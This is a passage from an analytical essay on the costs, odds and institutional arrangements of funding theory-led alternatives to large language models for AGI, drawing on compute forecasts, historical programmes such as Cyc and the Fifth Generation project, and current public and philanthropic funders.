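Some methods would also be hard to speed up. The 29-day figure depends on engineers being able to divide the work among 1,000 chips, which is difficult if the chips must constantly exchange data. Byrnes thinks this is manageable because most of the brain's connections are short, so most of the data traffic in a similar algorithm would stay inside one chip. Training would be harder to speed up if the system had to learn by controlling a real robot, since extra chips do not make the physical world run faster. He doubts this would matter much, because the system could learn mostly from video, books and simulations.

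### How costs rise if the method is less efficient than a brain

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because it did not fit what researchers had learned about neural networks. To train a transformative system with so little computation, they would need a model much more efficient than the brain and training tasks that give feedback within seconds. She suspected that some important abilities take much longer to test. She also suspected that training might have to reproduce part of what evolution did for the brain, which the anchor leaves out because it counts only what happens after birth.

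Her second reason was that companies could already afford such a run. If $30 million to $1 billion were enough to train a transformative system, she would have expected one of them to have done it.

Byrnes replies that a different kind of algorithm need not follow the scaling laws of neural networks, and that no company can run an algorithm nobody has discovered. The second reply is convincing but limited. The low price of training applies only after someone discovers the algorithm, so it is no evidence that the programme would succeed.

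Cotra also multiplied the anchor by an inefficiency factor, with a median of 1,000, because neural networks often need far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and human-made devices tend to take much more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so a further penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects a factor well below 1. He gives the example of a ring of 30 neurons whose only function is to produce a steady rhythm. A computer could calculate the same rhythm with one line of code instead of simulating every neuron.

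In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure behind the anchor, although they accept that AGI might need far fewer. The table shows the effect of these disagreements.

| Computation compared with the anchor | FLOP | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 10,000 chips |
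|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10²¹ | $1,400 | 4 minutes |
| The same | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 3 days |
| 1,000 times as much | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 8 years |
| 100,000 times as much | 10²⁹ | $139 billion | 790 years |

In the third row, training costs more than ten years of research in the middle case, and the programme would need about 100,000 chips to finish within ten months. The fourth row's cost is about what Meta plans to invest in 2026, and no theory-led programme could pay it without funding from a government or one of the largest companies.

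Byrnes has since become more optimistic about how little hardware is needed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, which is closer to the first row. Unlike Goertzel, he is not asking for money to build it. He thinks such cheap training would be dangerous because tens of thousands of groups could do it, and he hopes researchers will not find the method before they know how to make it safe.

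The anchor is a better guide for some theories than for others. The brain is evidence that at least one algorithm can learn within a human lifetime using a modest amount of computation, so a programme that copied that algorithm might need a similar amount. We can't assume the same of a programme that began with Hutter's universal AI, because even the computable version of his agent is far too slow to use.

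### Paying for failures

A single programme would probably fail, so a funder who wants a good chance of success has to consider paying for several. If each has a chance p of succeeding, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n programmes succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one programme fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail. The next table applies this to the middle case, using illustrative probabilities.

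| Programmes | Cost of research | Independent, p = 2% | Independent, p = 10% | p = 10%, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.85 billion | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | $4.25 billion | 10% | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | $8.5 billion | 18% | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | $17 billion | 33% | 88% | 20% |

In the last column, every programme depends on the same assumption, for example that the cortex runs one general learning algorithm. The assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each programme has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each programme still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 20%. Going from five programmes to twenty costs another $12.75 billion and raises the chance of at least one success by less than one percentage point.

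A funder would do better to choose programmes that could fail for different reasons. Suppose five programmes depend on one assumption, perhaps about the cortex, and five on another, perhaps from a mathematical theory of prediction. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, and a true assumption leads to success, the chance of at least one success is 36%, compared with 20% if all ten programmes depend on the same assumption.

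Real programmes would probably share more assumptions than their founders realised. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that when a scientific problem is public, many possible strategies for solving it are public too. Researchers who have read the same papers can easily make the same mistake.

The economist Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the case for funding parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, concluded that it is worth funding more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

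AGI clearly meets Nelson's first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the cost of training. If the final training run costs $1.4 million, research accounts for almost all the spending, and running ten full programmes costs nearly ten times as much as running one. If training costs billions, research is cheap by comparison, and it makes sense to try many approaches before choosing one to train at full scale.

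A funder can reduce the cost of parallel research by starting with small budgets. Ten teams on the low-case budget would cost $375 million over three years. Giving the best two the middle-case budget for another seven years would add $1.19 billion, for a total of about $1.6 billion instead of $8.5 billion.

This works only if three years of results show which teams deserve more money, and they may not. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it reaches human level, because it has to learn everything from scratch and cannot copy human text. He thinks most of the work comes before the method seems relevant to AGI, and the rest might take only 0 to 30 person-years, or up to $15 million at $500,000 per person-year. A review after three years could therefore end a programme that would have succeeded. Goertzel described a similar problem in 2010, when he thought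 he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to attract funders, but lacked the money to build one.

### The odds of finding the algorithms

The research cost per success depends more on p, the probability that a programme succeeds, than on any salary or chip price. If the programmes are independent, the average is $8.5 billion when p is 10% and $42.5 billion when p is 2%. Published forecasts help only indirectly in estimating p, because they cover AGI by any route.

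Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 60% chance that someone will invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They say the estimate is hard to make because nobody knows how to build such a system, but that progress is promising and more people are working on it. As evidence of the difficulty, they cite a project that spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons without getting it to crawl or eat. They also cite the slow progress of self-driving cars, although Waymo's expansion has weakened that example.

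They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at only 0.4% because they multiply the 60% by nine other probabilities, including a 40% chance of finding a way for AGI to learn faster than people do and a 16% chance that running it will cost less than $25 an hour. Other steps concern robots, chip production, regulation, war and pandemics. For a funder interested only in whether a research programme would find the right idea, the relevant figures are the 60% and perhaps the 40%, which multiply to 24%. A theory-led programme would account for only part of that chance. If a funder attributed a tenth of the 60% to one programme, p would be 6%.

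Tom Davidson took a different approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked what someone would believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. His method treats each unit of effort as a trial that could have succeeded.

The simplest version uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance, 1/X, based on how long other ambitious technologies have taken. With his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next m trials, after n failures, works out as:

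m / (X + n + m − 1)

He favoured values of X between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, n at 64 and m at 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Setting X at 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

He then replaced years with other measures of effort. In these versions, a trial is a given percentage increase in total researcher-years or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

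| What counts as a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The lower rows have higher chances because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, allowing more trials in the same period. He combined the versions to estimate a chance of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are, so LLM progress does not count for or against any route.

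In Davidson's researcher-year version, a dedicated programme might barely change the odds. The middle case would add 1,000 person-years over a decade, an increase of only 0.2% if the whole field of AI had already accumulated 500,000. If theory-led research were a separate field with only 5,000 person-years behind it, the same programme would be an increase of 20%. Both totals are invented, but the comparison shows that the programme's effect depends heavily on whether a year spent on a theory of intelligence is worth more than an average year of AI research.

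## What would it need besides money?

A theory-led programme would need a way to measure progress before it has a product, freedom to drop its founding theory, researchers willing to turn down better pay, and enough computing power to test whether an idea still works at a larger scale. These requirements come from five earlier programmes. Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc and the Human Brain Project each spent hundreds of millions and missed their biggest goals. Neural-network research under the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the company DeepMind both began outside the mainstream and changed the field.

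### Five programmes

| Programme | Years | Founding idea | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1993 | Logic can serve as the basis of both hardware and software | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Met its speed target, with almost no commercial effect |
| Cyc | From 1984, for about 40 years | A machine needs millions of hand-written statements of common sense before it can learn | About $200 million | Some commercial uses, but never the predicted self-teaching |
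| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | A model built up from the details of nerve cells can reproduce what the brain does | €607 million | Brain atlases and research tools, but no simulated brain |
| CIFAR's neural-network programme | From 2004 | The way brains learn can guide the design of learning machines | About $10 million over ten years | Helped to make deep learning the mainstream |
| DeepMind | From 2010 | One general agent can learn many tasks from reward | Early budget not public | Leading results in games, then a sale to Google |

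Japan's trade ministry wanted to lead in computing instead of catching up with foreign companies. Its advisers held well over a hundred meetings before choosing a goal, according to an account relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). They wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, each applying one rule to known facts. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers.

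The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel judged Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project an outstanding success, though he had known its leaders since 1979 and conceded that he might be biased. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) credits it with reaching 100 million inferences a second, but puts its economic impact at the time at "probably close to zero". Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project by arguing that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive.

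Douglas Lenat started Cyc to give a machine the knowledge that writers leave out because every reader has it, such as "You have to be awake to eat" (Lenat, 1995). He expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, counts about 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years of work, and concludes that the project failed. Cyc did find customers, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but he never managed to use it himself.

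The Human Brain Project has the fullest official review, which an expert panel wrote for the European Commission. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the project's original proposal, which promised shared computing tools for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions and produced over 3,000 publications. The panel praises the results warmly but acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands the human brain. According to a news feature carried by Redian News, the project did not achieve its goal of simulating the whole brain.

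CIFAR spent far less. It had supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks since 1987, when few other funders would. In 2004 he and his colleagues persuaded it to start a programme to study how brains learn and interpret what they see, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Bengio and LeCun among the programme's early members, but it was written for CIFAR, which has an interest in claiming credit. The $10 million also understates the cost, because members had university salaries and other grants.

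DeepMind has the closest link to the formal theory of intelligence, through its co-founder Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, according to Edge's *Shane Legg*. Neither DeepMind nor CIFAR's programme has produced AGI. They count as successes because other researchers adopted their methods, and much of that work now supports the scaling of language models.

Five famous cases are a biased sample. A large public project that disappoints leaves behind official reviews, while a small one that fails usually leaves only a few obscure papers. Suppose 200 groups with small budgets each had a 1% chance of success. About two would succeed and become famous, and someone who had heard only of those two would think that small budgets nearly always work. The cases can show how a programme got into trouble or avoided it, but not how often an arrangement succeeds.

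### A measure of progress before any product

Each of the three disappointing programmes had numbers to report. The Fifth Generation project counted inferences per second, which measured how fast a machine could do one kind of reasoning. The project could therefore hit its target without testing its central idea, that this kind of reasoning would lead to intelligence.

Cyc's count was even less informative. In 1986 Lenat estimated that finishing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of effort, and probably twice that. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years and written about 24 million rules and assertions, nearly 100 times his minimum. The important prediction was that Cyc would start to teach itself, and counting assertions could not show whether that was getting closer.

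The Human Brain Project set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. Pipa and colleagues report that it did especially well on the number of institutions that used its research platform, EBRAINS, or contributed data and models to it. These are sensible measures for a shared research service, but they don't show whether the project got any closer to emulating a brain.

Neural network researchers and DeepMind could compare their methods with rival ones on tests that other people had set. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A network from Hinton's group missed the right category with all five of its guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best competing entry. In 2013, before it had a product, DeepMind showed that one program could learn to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score. The program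 beat earlier learning programs on six of them.

An interim measure is therefore useful only if the theory could do badly on it. The table lists possible measures of this kind for claims that alternative programmes make now.

| Claim | Interim measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs less data | Data needed to reach a fixed score, compared with the best LLM recipe | The advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows |
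| The system keeps learning | Speed of learning a new task after thousands of others, and memory of the early ones | An untrained copy learns the new task faster |
| The system understands the effects of its actions | Success of its plans in settings absent from its training | It does no better than a system that imitates recordings |
| The system is general | Score on tasks that outsiders write after the design is final | Its developers have to adjust it for each task |

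Fixed benchmarks wear out quickly, as GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so comparisons with a current rival are safer than absolute scores.

A funder who applies even a good test too early can draw the wrong conclusion. Anyone who had required neural networks to win at image recognition in 2005 would have ended CIFAR's programme seven years before the ImageNet result. A fairer test would have been whether the networks were improving as they grew, and doing so faster than rival methods. Legg has faced the same difficulty with AGI. Patel began an interview with him by asking how to measure progress towards it concretely.

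### Freedom to drop the founding theory

The Fifth Generation project could change its tools but not its commitment to logic programming. It began with Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical facts and rules. Prolog had no built-in way of doing many things at once, so the researchers designed a replacement for their parallel machines, KL1, which was also a logic programming language. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that planners decided the details of each stage at the end of the one before, and that the research budget was to depend on what had been achieved. But this only helped the project choose among ways of using logic programming.

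The Fifth Generation project's hardware made its approach harder to abandon. The machines were built to run the programming language KL1, and much of the project's software needed them. When the project ended, the ministry paid for two more years of work, partly to move the software to ordinary computers. Bibel admits that by the time engineers finish a specialised machine, general-purpose ones might have improved enough to cancel out its advantage. Tick, who had worked at the project's research centre, notes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that critics could call the project naive for trying to leap past ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year.

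A theory-led programme that orders custom chips early would take the same risk. It could first test its ideas on standard chips, where they would run slowly, and buy custom chips once the theory had passed a test that rival theories had failed.

The Human Brain Project changed direction only after several hundred scientists publicly criticised its management and scientific approach in a July 2014 open letter to the European Commission. A 27-member mediation committee then recommended fewer activities, concrete objectives, and a larger role for research on cognition. The project had worked mainly upwards from cells and molecules, and it now brought back work that starts from behaviour and brain function. Pipa and colleagues write that it responded to the recommendations in full, yet the early dispute still divides the field.

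By the end, the project's main product was EBRAINS, a research service, and emulating the brain had become a distant hope. A project that is free to drop its theory can end up dropping its goal too. A funder could guard against this by writing down the goal and the theory separately. The goal might be a machine that learns any intellectual job, while the theory is a claim about how to build one, together with the results that would count against it.

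CIFAR's 2004 objectives were less restrictive, committing members to learning from the brain but not to a particular algorithm. In 2006 Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The network that won in 2012 skipped that step and relied on labelled photographs, backpropagation and faster chips. DeepMind was similarly flexible. It took its definition of a general agent from Legg's theory, but built its agents from neural networks and reinforcement learning rather than the weighted programs in Hutter's equation.

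There is also a good argument for keeping long-range goals fixed. Bibel thinks that doing so for so long was one of the Japanese project's great virtues. Hinton also kept working on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought he was wrong, and a funder who insisted on flexibility might have pushed him into something more fashionable. But Lenat was just as persistent with Cyc. Persistence looks like a virtue after a theory has succeeded, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

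The programme could let individual researchers stick stubbornly to their own theories while it moves money and computing power between rival theories as results come in.

### People who could earn more elsewhere

A programme usually needs the same researchers that the large AI companies want. The middle-case budget in the previous section allows $500,000 a year per person. If ten senior researchers each cost $2 million instead, the annual bill would rise by $15 million, or about 18%. The programme could afford that, but $2 million would not match the largest offers, and the pay gap might cause resentment among the other ninety people.

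CIFAR competed for researchers by offering them time for research and contact with sympathetic colleagues. It quotes Hinton as saying that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching. The later programme connected people who had few such colleagues at home. It also trained newcomers at a summer school, which had 28 participants in 2005 and now has over 2,700 alumni.

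This worked partly because neural networks were unpopular, so few companies were competing to hire the people who studied them. That changed once the method succeeded. According to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton directed the programme until 2013, the year Google bought his start-up. A programme starting today would face rich competitors from the beginning, and any success would make it harder to keep its staff.

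Many of the Fifth Generation project's researchers came from companies and universities and later returned to them. Tick considers their training an underrated success. They met engineers from rival companies, published internationally and earned an unusually high number of doctorates for a Japanese research organisation. Some then left their employers for other companies or universities. But short stays harm a programme whose theory takes years to learn, because its most experienced people keep leaving.

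DeepMind could offer recruits shares, and later Google's salaries and computers. A non-profit programme would have to rely more on other attractions, such as freedom to publish or ten years of guaranteed support. Computing power also helps with recruitment. With 2,000 chips and 100 staff, each person would have 20 chips on average, much more than most university researchers have access to.

### Enough compute to see whether an idea survives enlargement

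An idea that looks disappointing in a small model can be excellent in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that this was true of the most important advances in language models (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They were trying to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

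They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one to reach the same error, the gain is 10. Their work had three main steps:

1. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much extra computation the model then needed. Most components gave a gain of less than 2.
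2. They tested the improvements together. Including the switch to transformers, the total gain was 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.
3. They trained a series of transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They also trained a similar series of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before transformers, and compared how the two improved with size.

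Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the small-scale gain to about 76-fold. The published estimate was still roughly 290 times larger.

The third step explained much of the gap. The fitted curves have this form:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, A sets the starting level, and α sets how quickly the loss L falls as training compute C increases. For transformers α was 0.093 and for LSTMs it was 0.067, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the transformer's error above 1.9 but only 14% of the LSTM's. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high error to 29 times at a lower one, and to about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017.

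When the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, they give a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the rebalancing of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended accounts for another 3.7. The value of both advances depends on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

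The estimated total gain of 3,360 is much less certain than the difference in slopes. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the study took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers, and that LSTMs might scale better if researchers put as much work into tuning them.

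A small laboratory risks throwing away its best idea. Suppose a new method has the transformer's slope and an established method has the LSTM's, but the new method leaves 20% more reducible error at the smallest scale. The new method gains about 6% on the established one with each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs about three such increases to catch up. If the smallest run costs $1,000, the run in which the two methods draw level costs about $1 million. A team that tested only the smallest models would conclude that the new method was worse.

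Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones, and that limited computing power could keep researchers from even discovering some improvements.

The study also gives reason to hope that a laboratory could identify a promising method with little money. Its final experiments showed that one design improved faster than the other, using eight older graphics chips for three days, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in compute would shrink the new method's disadvantage from 20% to about 6%. A laboratory could see that trend by training three or four models along the way, long before the new method caught up.

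But small series have misled good researchers before. The mistaken emphasis on model size before 2022 came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in their experiments and to how they counted parameters. It mattered little within the range they tested but became expensive beyond that range.

Some abilities also appear without warning. RoboJEPA's models, for example, learned to push objects only with more training compute. A laboratory should therefore use a small series of models to predict how a larger one will perform, and publish the prediction before training the larger model.

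The amount of computing power needed also depends on how well the method suits existing chips. The table shows how long a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take, assuming a chip that suits the method performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| | 8 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The method runs as efficiently as an LLM | 47 days | 4.5 hours |
| The method runs at 1% of that efficiency | 13 years | 19 days |

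A university group with eight chips could therefore test an ordinary neural network at this scale, but not a design that runs poorly on standard chips. The middle-case programme could test both kinds of design. Neither the group nor the programme could detect a gain that appeared only at the scale of the largest models of 2026.

The older projects did not all depend equally on computing power. Neural networks were held back until chips got faster, although the 2012 network needed only two graphics cards, while AlphaZero used thousands of Google's chips. People had to write Cyc's knowledge by hand, so faster computers did little to lower its cost, which was $200 million for 30 million assertions, or about $7 each.

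### Where such a programme could live

No type of institution is good at everything the programme needs. The table rates five, based on judgements about typical cases. One of them, the focused research organisation, is a non-profit that assembles a start-up-like team for a fixed period, often about five years, to solve one defined problem.

| Form | Patience | Secrecy | Access to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
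| University institute | High, because senior staff have permanent posts | Low, because careers depend on publishing | Usually poor |
| Focused research organisation | Moderate, with a fixed end date | Usually low | Whatever its grant can buy |
| State agency | High in principle, but exposed to yearly budgets and politics | Low for civilian research, high for defence | Potentially very good, through national computing centres |
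| Venture-backed company | Low to moderate, depending on the founders' reputation | High | Good while investors stay confident |
| Unit inside a large laboratory | Depends on the parent company's priorities | High | Best |

State funding can last, as it did for the Fifth Generation project, which ran for 11 years even though the Japanese ministry had to negotiate its budget every year. Tick wanted to replace the project with a permanent institute for visitors, company trainees and new graduates, without pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline. He doubted that many would support the idea, because universities, national laboratories and companies could each see it as against their own interests, even if it would benefit Japan as a whole.

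CIFAR's programme does not fit any row exactly. Its members stayed at their own universities and met as a network, so it needed no large staff or building. Such a network is a cheap way to keep people working on an unpopular theory, but it cannot easily assign 50 engineers to make one algorithm run on thousands of chips.

A company that keeps its method secret can stop rivals from copying it, but outsiders can't check its interim results, and its own researchers may miss an objection that a critic would have seen at once. If the company publishes, an LLM company could adopt the idea and run it on far more chips. That would be a problem for investors, though a university or public agency funding the work could count it as success. Researchers who thought their method dangerous would have another reason not to publish.

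DeepMind began as a venture-backed company and became part of Google once it had results to show. Google gave it the computing power for much larger experiments, but DeepMind lost its independence, and Google has since made it responsible for large language models as well. A programme that wanted to stay independent could instead develop its theory in a university institute or a focused research organisation and arrange in advance for a larger partner to supply chips. The partner could hold back the chips until the team had correctly predicted the result of a medium-sized run, so that neither side would have to commit to the full cost based on the theory alone.

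## Which governments and foundations have reasons to pay for it?

Governments and foundations can pay for research that never becomes a product. Some already fund alternatives to scaling because they want to depend less on scarce chips and foreign companies, understand intelligence, or make AI safer. The largest commitment comes from the Astera Institute, a non-profit that has promised more than $1 billion over ten years for its AGI research. That would cover the $850 million middle-case programme described earlier.

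The table lists the main programmes with an announced budget. Some fund work on capability, meaning AI that can do more, and others fund work on guarantees, meaning strong evidence that an AI system or its output will not cause certain kinds of harm.

| Programme | Funder | Money | Seeks | Departs from LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astera's AGI division | Jed McCaleb, through Astera | More than $1 billion over ten years | Capability | Yes |
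| Astera Neuro | Jed McCaleb, through Astera | More than $600 million over ten years | Knowledge of the brain | Not an AI programme |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Both | Yes, in its aim |
| Next Frontier AI | SPRIND, a German federal agency | €125 million over two years | Capability | Not necessarily |
| SOFAIR and BOLD labs | UKRI, Britain's public research funder | Up to £60 million | Capability | Probably |
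| Safeguarded AI | ARIA, a British research agency | £59 million | Guarantees | No longer |

### China: fewer chips or more control?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives China a reason to want AI that needs fewer of them. But the most detailed study of Chinese interest in alternatives to scaling language models emphasises political control as a motive instead.

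*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that LLMs alone can reach general intelligence. Most want to add something to LLMs. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks scaling can still take LLMs a long way, but he also wants models that act in the world and borrow ideas from the brain.

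Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) on the premise that LLMs are a dead end, and compares their progress to climbing Everest to reach the moon. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argue that existing tests overstate what LLMs can do. In Zhu's theory, a general system must handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself, and act on built-in values that guide what it explores. BIGAI would have to change its design if he were wrong about the need for built-in values, so it is closer to a first-principles programme than most neolabs.

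Hannas and colleagues point out that the state could choose the values built into a machine like Zhu's, whereas LLMs are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect how they work. They think this political advantage probably helps explain official support.

The official documents still give LLMs more space. Beijing's 2023 plan for general AI has four items on LLMs and one on "new paths", which include brain-inspired AI and embodied AI (systems that learn by acting through a body). Hannas and colleagues give no total for the state's spending on alternatives, so that spending is hard to compare with Astera's.

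Their evidence from research papers is also mixed. They found 78 papers, judged 63 relevant, and highlighted 24 that address weaknesses of LLMs. Judging by the titles, about half of the 24 concern ways to prompt, adapt or test LLMs, and three describe brain-inspired networks. The papers show that Chinese researchers know the weaknesses of LLMs, but they don't show that many researchers have moved to a different design. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that leading groups are quietly abandoning scaling laws. That is hard to reconcile with China's own large investment in LLMs.

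The evidence for the chip motive is more indirect. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* cites the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used less computing power than its rivals, as a reminder that China may have other routes to AGI. But DeepSeek builds LLMs, so its example shows that a company can use fewer chips without abandoning LLMs.

Some alternatives would also need their own chips. Several of the Chinese groups study spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and are otherwise idle. This could save energy, but standard AI chips are poorly suited to such networks. One of the 24 papers describes Taichi, a chip that computes with light and is rated at 160 trillion operations a second per watt. A country that relied on such chips would no longer need to import the best graphics processors, but it would have to learn to mass-produce the new chips.

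### Public programmes in Britain, Germany and the United States

European funders state the independence motive openly. In June 2026 UKRI announced two university laboratories. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will look for ways of learning that do not need vast data centres. BOLD's director, Jakob Foerster, says Britain cannot win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies. The call for proposals was for research that commercial laboratories avoid because it is risky or at an early stage, according to C2D3's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*.

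The sums are small. Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first, and the remaining £44 million or so for the two depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026, only months after the announcement. If UKRI releases all the money and it lasts for the six years in the original call, each laboratory will have an average of £5 million a year, roughly half the low-case budget described earlier. According to UKRI, Britain has also set aside up to £250 million to give researchers more cloud computing, about four times the total for the two laboratories.

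Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, runs a competition called Next Frontier AI. In July it chose ten European teams, and each can receive up to €26.5 million (SPRIND, 2026). Ten full awards would total €265 million, more than twice the €125 million budget, so most teams will get much less. If three teams received the maximum, the other seven would get an average of €6.5 million.

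SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) excludes small improvements to existing architectures but accepts systems of many cooperating agents, which a team could build from LLMs. SPRIND also wants quick results. According to Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI*, the goal is at least three laboratories that develop their own models and run real products at scale. A public funder can therefore be nearly as impatient as an investor, and a team with a new theory of intelligence would struggle to have a product in two years.

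American agencies have mostly paid for the underlying science. In 2016 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began a programme costing about $100 million to find the brain's learning algorithms by mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The programme produced the map but no algorithm that has replaced those used in LLMs. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and its partners awarded $20 million over five years to an institute led by Columbia University that links AI with neuroscience.

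Hannas and colleagues want the US government to support several approaches to general AI. They warn that China could repeat its success with solar panels. It now makes at least 75% of the world's supply, following a state decision two decades ago. The comparison is imperfect because China made a known technology cheaper, while no one has yet discovered a working theory of general intelligence.

### Paying to understand the brain

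McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency and co-founded Astera, whose neuroscience and AGI programmes are supposed to work together. In December, Astera (2025) announced that Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects, would lead the neuroscience. Two months later, McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George, who came from Google DeepMind, would head the AGI division. The AGI commitment averages $100 million a year, or about 0.014% of the four largest companies' capital expenditure.

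Tsao's hypothesis is that the brain represents the world by combining simple units according to rules, much as a language combines words into sentences. Her team plans to test it as follows:

1. Record the activity of many neurons during a wide variety of sights and behaviours.
2. Work out the basic units and the rules that combine them.
3. Stimulate neurons to write in a new combination.
4. Check whether this produces the perception that the rules predict.

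For example, if the team knew the patterns for "red" and "square", the rules should predict which stimulation would make an animal respond as though it saw a red square. This test is a better interim measure than a count of papers or recordings because the theory could clearly fail it.

George's division has the harder task of turning such findings into a machine. It will study how a system can keep adapting, organise its memory in layers, and work out which of many earlier actions led to a rare reward. The Human Brain Project ended up with only research tools. To avoid this, Astera wants its engineers and neuroscientists to set problems for each other from the start.

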